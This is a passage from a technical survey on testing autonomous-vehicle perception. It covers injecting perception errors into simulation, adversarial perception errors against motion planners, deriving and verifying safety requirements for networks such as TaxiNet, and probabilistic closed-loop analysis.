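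Its experiments use pairs of scenes that are identical except that one contains an obstacle. In 24 pairs reconstructed from recorded drives, the model ran in a closed loop, updating its path as it drove. It had a frontal collision in about one in four runs without the added vehicle and about four in five with it, an increase of 54 percentage points with an uncertainty range of 33 to 75. The model drove 18 of the scenes without a collision when the vehicle was absent, but collided in 13 of those when it was present.

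The pairs show that the model failed to avoid the obstacle, since nothing else in the scene had changed. The pairs alone can't show whether it failed to detect the obstacle or detected it and did not brake. An engineer would need evidence from inside the model to find out, and the repair depends on the answer. More training images would help if the model missed the obstacle, but probably not if it detected the obstacle and did not brake.

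## What is learned by injecting perception errors directly into the simulation?

Fremont and colleagues replaced the estimates from TaxiNet's network with true values to find out whether the network had caused a failure. A tester can also do the reverse by adding a perception error to a simulated drive and checking whether the vehicle becomes unsafe. This way, the tester doesn't have to wait for the network to fail. Perception that is always wrong, as in the brake studies, is the most extreme error of this kind.

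A tester can inject errors into the sensor data or the perception output. For sensor data, the tester can add raindrops to a camera image rendered by the simulator, then have the real network process the damaged image. The perception output is the list of objects that the network passes to the rest of the software. The tester can delete a car from this list or change its position by a metre, without needing images or a network.

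Changing the list of detected objects takes far less computation than rendering sensor images. In *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026) argue that rendering needs too much graphics hardware for the huge numbers of test variations that regulators and safety-rating bodies now expect, though they give no timings. Changing the list also makes it easier to establish the cause of a crash. If a run is safe with a car on the list, and the same run crashes when the car is deleted, the deletion caused the crash. Raindrops added to an image may cause several misdetections at once, so the same comparison can show that the raindrops mattered but not which misdetection caused the crash.

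Disturbing the sensor data has the advantage of producing errors that the real network makes, at least on simulated images. A tester who edits the object list could invent an error that the network would never make.

### Fitting a perception error model

One way to get realistic errors is to learn them from data. A perception error model replaces the sensors and networks by adding errors to the true state of the simulated world. To fit one, engineers run a detector on recorded drives in which people have labelled every object. They match the detections to the labels, note which objects the detector missed and how far off the others were, and look for patterns in these errors. An invented model for cars might look like this.

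| True distance | View of the car | Share detected | Standard deviation of position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 m | clear | 99% | 0.2 m |
| 20 to 40 m | clear | 95% | 0.4 m |
| 20 to 40 m | half hidden | 80% | 0.7 m |
| 40 to 60 m | half hidden | 50% | 1.2 m |

Suppose a simulated car is 30 m away and half hidden. At each time step, the error model deletes the car from the object list with a probability of 20%. Otherwise, it draws a position error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7 m and adds it to the car's true position. The planner receives the result as if it came from a detector.

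Real models usually replace the table with a formula or a small neural network. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict whether BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar data, detects each car and how far off its estimate of the car's position is. They trained the network on 90% of the validation scenes in nuScenes, the collection of recorded drives, and kept the rest for checking it.

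A model can match all these averages and still give the wrong crash rate if it draws each error independently. Suppose a detector misses a car in 10% of images. With independent draws, the chance that it misses the car in five particular consecutive images is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. But if each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance is $0.1 \times 0.8^4$, or about 4%. The overall miss rate is 10% in both cases. In the earlier braking example, five misses in a row were enough to violate the specification.

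Errors can also depend on one another within a single image. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) point out in *EMPERROR* that most earlier models disturb each object separately. Camera-based detectors can register the same car twice at different distances, or give a row of parked cars similar wrong headings, and models that treat objects separately can't reproduce either error. Many also can't produce phantom objects, because they only modify objects that exist.

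EMPERROR takes as input all the objects in a scene, a map, and 32 random numbers for each object. Changing the random numbers produces different patterns of errors for the same scene. The model also has 128 spare places that can become phantom objects or duplicates. Hanselmann and colleagues trained it to imitate three camera-based detectors and compared its precision with theirs at different levels of recall. For the detector DETR3D, the mismatch was 0.038, compared with 0.052 for the best of the simpler models. Without the spare places it was 0.051, so almost all of the improvement came from them.

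### Faults in cameras and lidars

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected errors into the sensor data. Their tool, FADE, simulates 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults, such as a cracked lens or a lidar knocked out of position. The test system was again Apollo, which combines the two sensors so that one can compensate for the other.

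For each fault, they generated 100 driving scenarios and ran each with and without the fault. They counted a safety violation only if the run without the fault had none. A genetic algorithm then varied the details of the fault, such as the angle of the lidar, to bring the car closer to a collision and farther from its normal path. The table gives the average number of violations over ten repetitions.

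| Camera fault | Violations | Lidar fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Wrong angle | 95 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Wrong position | 90.6 |
| Covered lens | 25.8 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Rain, snow or dirt on the sensor | 85.8 |
| Dust on the lens | 1.8 | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Wrong angle | 0.6 | Noise from faulty circuits | 51 |

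A camera at the wrong angle hardly ever caused a violation, while a lidar at the wrong angle nearly always did. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo relies on the lidar for distances and uses the camera mainly to recognise what an object is. When the lidar is misaligned, every distance is wrong, and combining the sensors doesn't correct this. Apollo performed best with camera faults that left the outlines of objects visible, such as a thin layer of dust.

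A camera fault that shifted the image's colours made Apollo misread traffic lights. When the image turned reddish, Apollo took a green light for red and stopped at the junction. When the image turned yellowish, it took a yellow light for green and drove on.

The genetic algorithm looked for the most harmful version of each fault, so the table does not show how often a broken lens would cause an accident. When Tian and colleagues chose each fault's details at random instead, they found fewer violations. The counts also combine collisions with speeding, running a red light, blocking other road users and failing to reach the destination. Some violations may not involve a misdetected object, because a shifted lidar may also cause the car to misjudge its own position.

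### Six kinds of error at one junction

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) injected perception errors directly into the simulation. They use "hallucination" for any wrong output of perception, including a missed object. Their simulated car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights, choosing a gap between five cars that had right of way. They kept the controller simple so that the effect of each error would be easier to trace.

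Nascimento and colleagues ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them. Both groups included ordinary sensor noise, so even the baseline runs had imperfect perception. They report the odds of a collision, which is the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without. Their regression figures imply roughly the following shares of runs with a collision.

| Injected error | Odds relative to baseline | Runs with a collision |
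|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3% |
| A car is missing | 5.20 | 6.3% |
| A whole region is invisible | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| All positions are rotated around the car | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| A phantom car appears | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| All information arrives late | 1.81 | 2.3% |
| All distances to the junction are scaled | 1.46 | 1.9% |

The effect of scaled distances was not statistically significant. But the study had only about 500 runs with this error, and the uncertainty range for the odds is 0.68 to 2.74, so the result does not show that the error is harmless.

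The details of an error mattered as much as its type. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect on collisions, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating all positions 25° to the right raised the odds to 7.23 times the baseline, but rotating them to the left did not raise the odds. Collisions were rarer than in the baseline when the injected error affected the third of the five cars. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout of the junction and the timing of the traffic, so the ranking in the table could change at another junction.

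The duration of an error seems to have mattered more than the published comparison suggests. In half of the injected runs, the simulator randomly applied or withheld the error in each cycle of about 15 milliseconds, and about 3.0% of these runs ended in a collision. In the other half, the random choice was made once at the start and any error lasted for the whole run. About 4.8% of these runs ended in a collision. But the probability of applying the error was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so on average only 18% of the runs in this second half contained an error. If the rest had collisions at the baseline rate, about 20% of the runs with a lasting error ended in a collision.

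The same arithmetic casts doubt on another result. Nascimento and colleagues report that lasting errors reduced the average minimum distance to other cars by 1.73 m, from 8.62 m. If only 18% of the runs contained an error, the distance in those runs would need to fall by about 9.5 m, which is more than the original 8.62 m. Something else presumably differed between the two groups of runs. The collision figures look sounder, since the odds of a collision were close to the baseline when errors were rare and rose to 8.53 times the baseline when the error probability was 50%.

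### Errors caused by darkness, rain and overlapping cars

Fei and colleagues, at Volvo Cars and partner organisations, make the injected errors depend on conditions in the scene. Their model calculates how fog, droplets on the lens and sensor noise reduce an object's contrast in the camera image. It treats a contrast-to-noise ratio below about 3 as too low for detection and one above about 6 as normally high enough. The tester sets the weather and the light, and the model works out how likely each error is. The simulator then changes the object list accordingly while the driver-assistance software controls the car.

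Perception errors were injected in three situations. In the first, the car approached a stationary vehicle in the dark, and the vehicle disappeared from the object list for short periods. The car braked almost exactly as it did with perfect perception, probably because the software filters out brief gaps. In the second, the car followed another vehicle through fog and rain. The perceived size and distance of that vehicle fluctuated, which made the car's acceleration uneven but hardly changed its speed.

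Only the third situation led to a clearly wrong reaction. A vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed another one in front of it. While the two overlapped in the image, the model sometimes merged them into one wide object that seemed closer than either vehicle was, and the car slowed sharply when it didn't need to. Detectors can make this error because they delete overlapping boxes to avoid reporting an object twice, and they may delete a real vehicle in the process.

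Fei and colleagues describe individual examples and give no collision rates. They also built the model from physical relationships and engineering assumptions, and have not yet calibrated it against real sensor data.

### Good perception scores that end in a crash

In the first two of these situations, the car coped with repeated perception failures. Sadeghi and colleagues looked instead for errors that would score well on the usual perception benchmarks but still make the car crash. They call these adversarial perception errors, by analogy with adversarial images, which look normal to people but make a classifier give the wrong answer.

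They used two scores, each with a maximum of 1. The nuScenes detection score combines average precision with the errors in position, heading and other properties. The other score also penalises the longest unbroken gap in detection, because the tracker, which links detections over time, can usually bridge short gaps.

Before searching, they tuned the driving system until 100 random draws from their error model caused no collision in any of five scenarios. By the $3/n$ rule, this at best bounds the failure rate at 3% per scenario, and the bound may not hold if they used the same draws for tuning. The search had three steps.

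1. Hide one car at a time for the whole run, and keep the cars whose absence causes a collision.
2. Shorten the gap by repeated halving. If hiding a car for all of a 10-second run causes a crash, try hiding it only from second 5 onwards. If that also causes a crash, try from second 7.5, and otherwise from second 2.5. Then shorten the gap from the other end in the same way.
3. Make random changes. Restore some of the missing detections, but with small errors in position and heading. Keep a change if the score rises and the car still crashes.

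The last step starts from a crash because small random errors added to correct perception would almost never cause one, which would leave the search with nothing to improve.

The next table gives the errors the search found when it maximised the score with the gap penalty. All of them led to a collision.

| Manoeuvre | Missed detections | Mean position error | Score with gap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
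| Left turn across traffic | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.97 |
| Overtaking a stationary vehicle | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.98 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.98 |
| Following a car at constant speed | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.88 |

Most of the errors the search found scored higher than 99% of real nuScenes scenes do with BEVFusion. With the gap penalty, most scored higher than every real scene.

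These scores average over all cars and all moments. They are high because the search never added phantom objects and left cars that played no part in the collision almost perfectly detected. The errors clustered when the car was close to the one it hit, which is when a few decimetres matter most, and a mean over the whole run does not show this.

Sadeghi and colleagues also added random changes to the errors they had found. As the changes grew, the share of runs with a crash fell quickly, while the perception scores fell slowly. Up to a point, making perception worse made the car safer, because the changes disrupted the pattern of errors that caused the crash.

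An accuracy requirement such as "score at least 0.95" therefore can't guarantee safety. Limiting the length of detection gaps wouldn't be enough either, since the left-turn crash involved only one missed detection. A useful requirement has to specify which objects must be detected, how accurately and at which moments, and simulation can help work this out.

The search starts with cars that, if never detected, cause a collision, so it would miss crashes like the earlier swerve, which needed intermittent detection.

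### How much worse can plausible errors get?

Hanselmann and colleagues used EMPERROR to test a planner that had learned from human driving. For each nuScenes scene, they searched for random numbers that would bring the planned path closer to another road user. They limited how far each number could move from its average to keep the errors plausible. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path for the next three seconds led to a collision.

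| Detector | Real detector output | Typical EMPERROR output | Search within 1 standard deviation | Search within 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 6.28% |

The second and third columns are similar, which suggests that EMPERROR's typical errors affect this planner about as much as those of the real detectors. The largest increase, from 3.36% to 6.20%, is 2.8 percentage points, which Hanselmann and colleagues report as a relative increase of 85%. The errors most often affected the planner's speed. In stationary traffic, for example, a small set of wrong detections could make it accelerate or brake suddenly.

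The planner produced one path from one set of detections, and the other road users followed their recorded paths. A real car would receive new detections a moment later and might correct its plan, so these figures are not crash rates for a car in motion. Hanselmann and colleagues also don't report how often the planner's paths led to collisions with perfect perception, so it is unclear how much of the original 3.4%, if any, is due to perception errors.

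### Would the network ever make these errors?

An engineer could object that these results prove little if the real network never makes the injected errors. If the left turn is safe except when perception fails in one exact pattern over 384 detections, that pattern may never occur on the road.

Fitting the error model to a real detector answers part of this objection. Hanselmann and colleagues compared the errors behind their successful attacks with DETR3D's real errors on the same recordings, and found that the attack errors were similar in size or smaller. However, errors that are each ordinary can still be very unlikely in combination. In a normal distribution, a single number falls within three standard deviations of the average 99.7% of the time, but dozens of numbers would very rarely be near that limit at once. Hanselmann and colleagues also penalised unlikely combinations during the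 search, which reduces this problem without removing it. A fitted model is also based only on the conditions in its recordings, so it may be wrong about a snowstorm or a new type of vehicle.

Another answer is to check how likely the whole pattern is. Sadeghi and colleagues found that their crash-causing patterns were more likely, according to their error model, than 95% to 99% of BEVFusion's real results. But a pattern can be more likely than most real results and still be very unlikely to occur. If a coin lands on heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet its probability is only about 1 in $10^{22}$. Similarly, an error model will usually assign a higher probability to a nearly perfect run than to a typical one, and the crash-causing patterns were nearly perfect.

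The risk depends on the total probability of all the patterns that cause a crash. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nobody can compute the total in practice. The experiment with random changes suggests that each pattern occupies only a small region, but there could be many such regions. Their results therefore don't show whether the risk is acceptable.

For broader types of error, an engineer can estimate the risk with the same kind of weighted sum that Zhao and colleagues use for types of driving, multiplying how often each error occurs by how often it leads to a crash and adding the results. Suppose that a detector misses a car for a single image in one drive out of ten, and that this leads to a crash once in 100,000 such cases. Suppose also that it misses a car for two seconds in one drive out of 10,000, and that one in five of these cases ends in a crash. The short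 misses contribute a risk of one in a million per drive, and the long ones contribute 20 in a million. The engineer should work on the long misses first because they contribute twenty times as much risk, despite being a thousand times rarer. Injection can show how often an error leads to a crash, but estimating how often the error occurs requires data about the real detector. This estimate is hardest to make for the rare errors that matter most.

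The most direct check is to render the scene in which the injected error caused a crash, vary the light, the weather and the colours, and see whether the real network makes a similar error. If it does and the car crashes, the engineer has a counterexample for the whole system, at least in simulation. If it doesn't, the error may still occur in an image that nobody rendered. Even then, the injected error may expose a weakness in the planner that the engineer can fix. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend their method partly for finding such weaknesses.

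## How do crash-causing errors narrow what must be proved about the network?

A requirement that the network is always right forbids harmless errors as well as dangerous ones. An engineer who knows which errors cause crashes can write a weaker requirement, which should be easier to prove. The weaker requirement may cover fewer inputs, and it may allow more than one output for the same input.

### A requirement for the toy brake

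In the toy example, the car needs 36 m to stop from 18 m/s, and its camera can detect a stopped car from 40 m away. The network therefore has to detect the stopped car while it is between 40 m and 36 m away. After the first detection the car brakes until it stops, so later images make no difference.

Let $f(I) = 1$ mean that the network detects a car in image $I$. The requirement that it never misses one is

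$$\forall I:\ I \text{ shows a car} \ \Rightarrow\ f(I) = 1,$$

where $\forall$ means "for all". Nobody can define "shows a car" for every possible list of pixels. The weaker requirement doesn't need this definition because it starts from scenes. Let $R(x, d, b)$ be the image that the renderer produces for a car at lateral position $x$ and distance $d$ with brightness $b$. At ten images a second, a car travelling at 18 m/s moves 1.8 m between images. If the first image comes at 40 m, the next two come at 38.2 m and 36.4 m, and the fourth is too late. The requirement is

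$$\forall x, b \in [0,1]:\ f(R(x, 40, b)) = 1 \ \text{ or }\ f(R(x, 38.2, b)) = 1 \ \text{ or }\ f(R(x, 36.4, b)) = 1.$$

The new requirement covers far fewer inputs. The brake studies used distances up to 200 m, and the range from 36 to 40 m is 2% of that. The requirement also allows more errors. Three images with two possible answers each give eight output patterns. Requiring the network to be always right allows only one of them, while the new requirement allows seven and rules out only three misses in a row.

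The first image won't always come at exactly 40 m. It can come anywhere in the last $0.1v$ metres before the next one, which gives the general requirement

$$\forall v,\ x,\ b,\ \forall d_1 \in (40 - 0.1v,\ 40]:\ \exists k \ge 0:\ d_k' > S(v)\ \text{ and }\ f(R(x, d_k', b)) = 1,$$

with $d_k' = d_1 - 0.1vk$ for the distance at the $k$-th image after the first, $S(v)$ for the stopping distance, and $\exists$ for "there is". The number of images that are certain to arrive in time depends on the speed.

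| Speed (m/s) | Distances at which detection is in time | Images certain to arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5 | 40 to 30.9 m | 5 |
| 17 | 40 to 32.6 m | 4 |
| 18 | 40 to 36.0 m | 2 |
| 18.5 | 40 to 37.8 m | 1 |
| 19 | 40 to 39.6 m | 0 |

At 19 m/s even a perfect network may get its first image too late. The earlier limit of 19.1 m/s for perfect perception assumed detection at exactly 40 m. With ten images a second, the limit is the speed at which $S(v) = 40 - 0.1v$, or about 18.6 m/s. Above that speed no network can meet the requirement, so the engineer has to limit the speed or use a faster camera.

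The requirement does not limit false alarms. A network that reports a car in every image satisfies it, even though the vehicle would never reach its destination. The engineer needs a second requirement to limit false alarms, which would have to come from a different hazard, such as a lorry following close behind.

### Turning counterexamples into rules

The toy requirement comes from a formula for the stopping distance. Without such a formula, an engineer could look for what the crashes found by a search have in common. The simplest method is to group crashes that lie close together in the semantic feature space and draw a box around each group. A box can include safe scenes between the crashes, and it can leave out crashes that the search didn't find.

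Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, extracted more precise rules. They tested the detector SqueezeDet on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using four Scenic programs, each with a fixed camera position. For each program, they rendered 950 images for finding rules and another 950 for testing them. They labelled each image "correct" or "incorrect" and kept the scene parameters that produced it.

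Kim and colleagues used two methods to find rules. A decision tree splits the scenes repeatedly, for example at a distance of 9 m, so that each part contains mostly one label. The other method, anchors, starts from a single scene and looks for conditions that almost guarantee the same label in similar scenes. Each rule is a condition on scene parameters, so they could add it to the Scenic program and generate more scenes that fit it. They checked each failure rule this way with 500 new images.

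| Scene | Correct, all scenes | Correct, best success rule | Incorrect, all scenes | Incorrect, best failure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car intruding over a traffic island | 65.3% | 89.4% | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 72.3% | 82.3% | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging in low sun | 61.7% | 79.4% | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Car cutting in, with oncoming traffic | 89.6% | 96.2% | 10.4% | 57.3% |

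In the first scene, the detector usually failed when the other car was a certain model, less than 8.84 m away and in a certain part of the road. It did well when the car was more than about 11 m away, though an engineer would probably have expected it to do better at close range than at a distance.

These failure rules describe where failures are common, but their recall on the test images was very low. They covered only a small share of the incorrect images, and some covered none. For example, the rule for the fourth scene applies only to scenes with three particular car models, and it also limits their colours. If the program chose each model at random from the 14 available, these three would occur together in only one scene in 2,744, so a test set of 950 images would probably contain no example.

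The labels also describe detection in single images, not crashes. An image counted as correct if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.8. If the detector found the only car in the image but drew two boxes around it, the score was 0.67 and the image counted as incorrect, although a brake would have responded properly. Even a complete miss may not matter, because the toy brake relies on its radar at 8.84 m. The failures in the first scene would therefore fall outside the brake's requirement. To find rules about crashes, an engineer could use the same methods but label each scene by whether its robustness value is negative.

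### Finding tolerable errors by simulation

An engineer can try to map the errors that a vehicle tolerates instead of describing its failures. Singh, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, propose to derive accuracy requirements from simulated driving scenarios. They start from the world model, the list of objects and positions that perception passes to the planner. As in the injection experiments, they would add an error $\gamma_t$ to the true state at each time step $t$. Each run then has a sequence of errors $(\gamma_0, \dots, \gamma_T)$, which is either safe or unsafe. They call the border around the safe sequences the safe contour.

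The engineer then translates the contour into requirements on components. Some limit how far the vehicle may misjudge its own position, lengthwise and sideways. Others set the distances in front, behind and to the side within which perception must detect every object, label it correctly and draw a box that overlaps the true one well enough. These distances can differ between scenarios. Singh and colleagues suggest that a motorway needs both few misses and few false alarms, while in a pedestrian zone few misses may be enough.

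A five-second run with ten steps a second gives a search space of 50 dimensions, even with only one error per step. To make the search easier, Singh and colleagues suggest ignoring objects that could not collide with the vehicle, excluding absurd errors such as a car in the sky, and using a simple simulator that skips sensors and perception. They expect such a simulator to be 100 to 1,000 times faster. They also suggest first finding the largest tolerable error at each step while keeping all other errors at zero. That gives only an outer limit. For example, with the toy brake at 18 m/s and the first image at 40 m, the car tolerates a miss in any one of the three images but not in all three.

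Singh and colleagues describe a method but report no experiments. They say that a vehicle will be safe if its observed errors are smaller than those in the safe set. This assumes that a smaller error is never more dangerous than a larger one, but Sadeghi and colleagues found adversarial errors for which adding more error often prevented the crash. A contour drawn through sampled points may therefore enclose unsafe sequences that nobody simulated.

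### Computing the requirement without the network

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* replaces sampling with an exhaustive analysis of the controller and the vehicle. Its example is TaxiNet, the system that steers an aircraft by camera. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and within 35° of its direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the taxiway into three strips and the heading into three ranges, so the network has nine possible outputs. The controller responds to each with a command to go left, right or straight on.

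The analysis lets the network give any answer at any moment. A program explores every state that the controller and the aircraft can reach, finds the states that lead to a violation, and works back to the last estimate before each one. Forbidding those estimates gives the weakest assumption, the least demanding requirement that guarantees safety. The modelled system is safe exactly when the combined camera and network satisfy this assumption.

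The analysis therefore covers intermittent errors like those in the swerve example. The program doesn't have to try every sequence of answers separately because many of them lead to the same state, and the TaxiNet model has only 99 states.

The published result lists which estimates are safe in each situation. In the table, "right" and "left" refer to the outer strips of the taxiway.

| True position and heading | Safe estimates, out of nine | Commands they produce |
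|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | 9 | any |
| Centre, turned left | 6 | right or straight on |
| Centre, turned right | 6 | left or straight on |
| Left, straight | 6 | right or straight on |
| Right, straight | 6 | left or straight on |
| Left, turned left | 3 | right |
| Right, turned right | 3 | left |

The requirement permits 39 of the 63 combinations of true state and estimate, while a perfectly accurate network would use only seven. For example, when the aircraft is on the right and turned right, the network is allowed to report that it is in the centre and turned right, because the controller steers left either way.

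This makes a large difference for a real network. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured how often TaxiNet made each error on a set of 11,108 images. If position and heading errors are independent, as their model assumes, then in the state "right, turned right" the network's estimate is exact in about 31% of cases and safe in about 74%. In the model, a single unsafe estimate in this state takes the aircraft off the taxiway or past 35°. So this network fails even the weaker requirement, but the engineers know which errors to remove. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner uses such conditions to help set requirements for the network.

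The analysis also scales to finer divisions. With 101 strips the network has 303 possible outputs, and the program computed a requirement in about 82 seconds on a laptop. This requirement refers only to the network's estimates, not the aircraft's true position, so a monitor can check it while the aircraft is moving and stop the system before a violation.

The monitor has to be stricter than the table because it has no access to the aircraft's position. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* had already noted that engineers may have to accept a stronger assumption than necessary to get one that the system can check as it runs. In the TaxiNet analysis, the monitor keeps the modelled aircraft safe, but the probability that it intervenes approaches 1 as the run gets longer. The probability rises more slowly for a more accurate network.

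The guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft. In the three-strip version, an aircraft in the centre strip that is pointing right and keeps going straight always reaches the right-hand strip in one step. A real aircraft could take more or less time to get there. A proof for the real aircraft would have to show that the model includes all of these possibilities.

### Proving a property when the network takes pixels

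A proof must establish what the network has to do and show that the network does it. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider the second step infeasible for TaxiNet. Its network has 24 layers, and nobody has an exact mathematical model of the camera and everything that can appear in front of it.

Programs that verify neural networks exist, but they need a precise description of the inputs. Such a program takes a range for each input and checks whether the output can ever fall in a forbidden set. For the toy brake, the obvious ranges are those of position, distance and brightness, but the network takes pixels. An engineer can close this gap by joining the renderer to the network:

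$$h(x, d, b) = f(R(x, d, b)).$$

The combined function has three inputs instead of 1.8 million. A verifier can calculate a lower limit on the detection score over a box of scenes. If the limit is above the detection threshold, the network detects the car in every scene in that box. If not, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part. Unlike a search, which tests only sampled scenes, this also covers all the scenes between them.

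Most verifiers accept only simple types of network, so they cannot analyse an ordinary graphics program. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains a second neural network, the generator, to act as the renderer. The paper again studies an aircraft that steers by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, and two numbers that represent other variations, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. It produces an 8 by 16 pixel greyscale image, the size the steering network requires.

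They trained the generator on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane. The first version was too complex for the verifier, so they trained a simpler one with four layers of 256 units to imitate it. The proof then had three steps.

1. Divide all combinations of position and heading into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle that the network could choose for any state in the cell and any image the generator could produce.
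3. Use these limits to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

If no path from a cell leads off the runway, the aircraft is safe from every state in that cell. Katz and colleagues proved this for all positions on the runway, as long as the initial heading error was fairly small. They also proved that an aircraft starting within 10° of the right heading reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The result was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards. The calculation includes some movements that the aircraft can't make, so a path off the runway may not be real.

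No search can provide a proof like this about a closed loop with a camera, but the proof relies on narrow assumptions. The 128-pixel images are about 14,000 times smaller than the colour images in the brake studies. The guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce, and Katz and colleagues had to restrict two of the generator's inputs because extreme values often gave distorted images.

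To check how complete the generator was, Katz and colleagues found the closest generated image for each of the 10,000 training images. Even the worst match differed only slightly, in the angle of an edge line. But the generator had learned from these images, so the check doesn't show how well it covers new ones. The training images all came from one 200 m stretch of runway, and other weather and times of day were left to future work. A proof based on this generator would not cover the conditions in which TaxiNet failed, such as the runway intersection and the afternoon shadows.

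*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) also uses a generator in place of the camera, and notes that there is still no established method for mathematically modelling the wide range of real images.

### Probabilities instead of proof

If a network sometimes violates its requirement, as TaxiNet does, a yes-or-no proof can't say how dangerous the system is. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) answers a different question: how likely is a violation? It replaces the camera and network with a table of probabilities,

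$$\alpha(s, \hat{s}) = \Pr[\text{the network outputs } \hat{s} \text{ when the true state is } s],$$

which it estimates from test images of each state. A program then combines this table with models of the controller and the aircraft and calculates the probability of an accident. The network can be of any size because the method only runs it and never analyses its weights. The result holds if the test images represent what the camera will record in each state.

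A single table can hide large differences. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* reports that TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The 2025 method therefore uses a separate table for each condition. It summarises a period of driving in one condition with a matrix $A$, which describes how the aircraft moves between safe states, and a vector $b$, which gives the probability of an accident from each state. For two periods in a row, the accident probabilities are

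$$b_1 + A_1 b_2.$$

The first term covers accidents in the first period. The second term covers aircraft that survive the first period, whichever safe state they end it in, and then have an accident in the second period. For example, if there were only one safe state, and the accident risk were 1% in a first period of bright light and 10% in a second period of darkness, the total risk would be $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.10$, or 10.9%.

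Engineers can also use this calculation in reverse, choosing the highest acceptable accident probability and computing the starting conditions that keep the system below it. A further rule bounds the risk when the order of environmental conditions is not known in advance. But it covers only the conditions for which someone has collected images, so a table for bright light and another for darkness do not cover fog.

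### What the known failures leave out

The requirements for the toy brake and for TaxiNet came from models of how the vehicle moves. A requirement built only from counterexamples is weaker. Let $H$ be the set of all cases in which a misdetection causes a crash, and let $C$ be those that a search has found. $H$ normally contains cases that are not in $C$, so a network that makes no errors in $C$ can still err in every other case in $H$.

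Suppose a search of the toy brake finds crashes only in scenes with brightness below 0.25. An engineer writes the requirement "between 36 and 40 m, detect the car whenever brightness is below 0.25", and a verifier proves that the network satisfies it. The proof is correct, but the network may still miss a white car in bright sunlight. Retraining on known failures can make this worse, as it did for TaxiNet.

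Finding more counterexamples enlarges $C$ but doesn't show that it is complete. A safe requirement must instead be based on a region that provably contains all of $H$. The region of uncertainty was meant to serve this purpose, but its borders come from sampled simulations. Dreossi and colleagues name two things that would turn their method into a proof, but leave both to future work.

The first requirement is a verifier that can prove the system safe both with perfect perception and with perception that is always wrong. The engineer would have to know that every scene outside the region is safe whatever the network does. For a car that steers, those scenes must also be safe when the network is wrong only some of the time.

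The second is a systematic way to cover the entire region, because a falsifier picks out the most likely failures and leaves parts of it unchecked. The verifier would have to take each part and either prove that the network makes no harmful error there or split it further, until no parts were left to check.

Later work has achieved each part separately. Păsăreanu and colleagues analyse every possible sequence of estimates, but they use a simplified aircraft model and prove nothing about the network. Katz and colleagues cover a region of starting states, using tiny images from one stretch of runway. Neither study gives a proof for a full-size camera network in varied conditions.

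### Setting priorities and refuting requirements

An incomplete set of failures still helps engineers decide what to work on. They can use the rules that Kim and colleagues found to choose which scenes to render next. If they label scenes by whether a crash occurs, they can also use the rules to decide which detection errors to fix first.

Counterexamples can also refute a proposed requirement. Suppose an engineer watches the toy brake at 18 m/s, with the first image at 40 m, and concludes that two missed images in a row are acceptable. A search that varies the starting distance may try a first image at 38.5 m. The network misses the car there and again at 36.7 m, then detects it at 34.9 m, too late to prevent a crash. The network stayed within the proposed limit, so the limit is wrong.

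A harmless misdetection can show that a requirement is too strict. The misdetection at 25 mph and 45 m in the Simulink study was harmless, so detecting the obstacle in that picture was not necessary for safety. But an engineer who relaxes the requirement for 25 mph can't assume that it is safe to relax it in the same way for 27 mph, where the car crashed.

A search that finds no failures can't certify a requirement, because certification is a claim about every scene the requirement covers. The engineer would need to prove both that the requirement is sufficient for safety and that the network satisfies it in every one of those scenes.

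## Do failures found in simulation recur with a real vehicle?

A counterexample from a simulator is worth an engineer's time only if something similar can happen to the real vehicle. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* by repeating simulated tests on a track with a real car.

### A hesitating pedestrian

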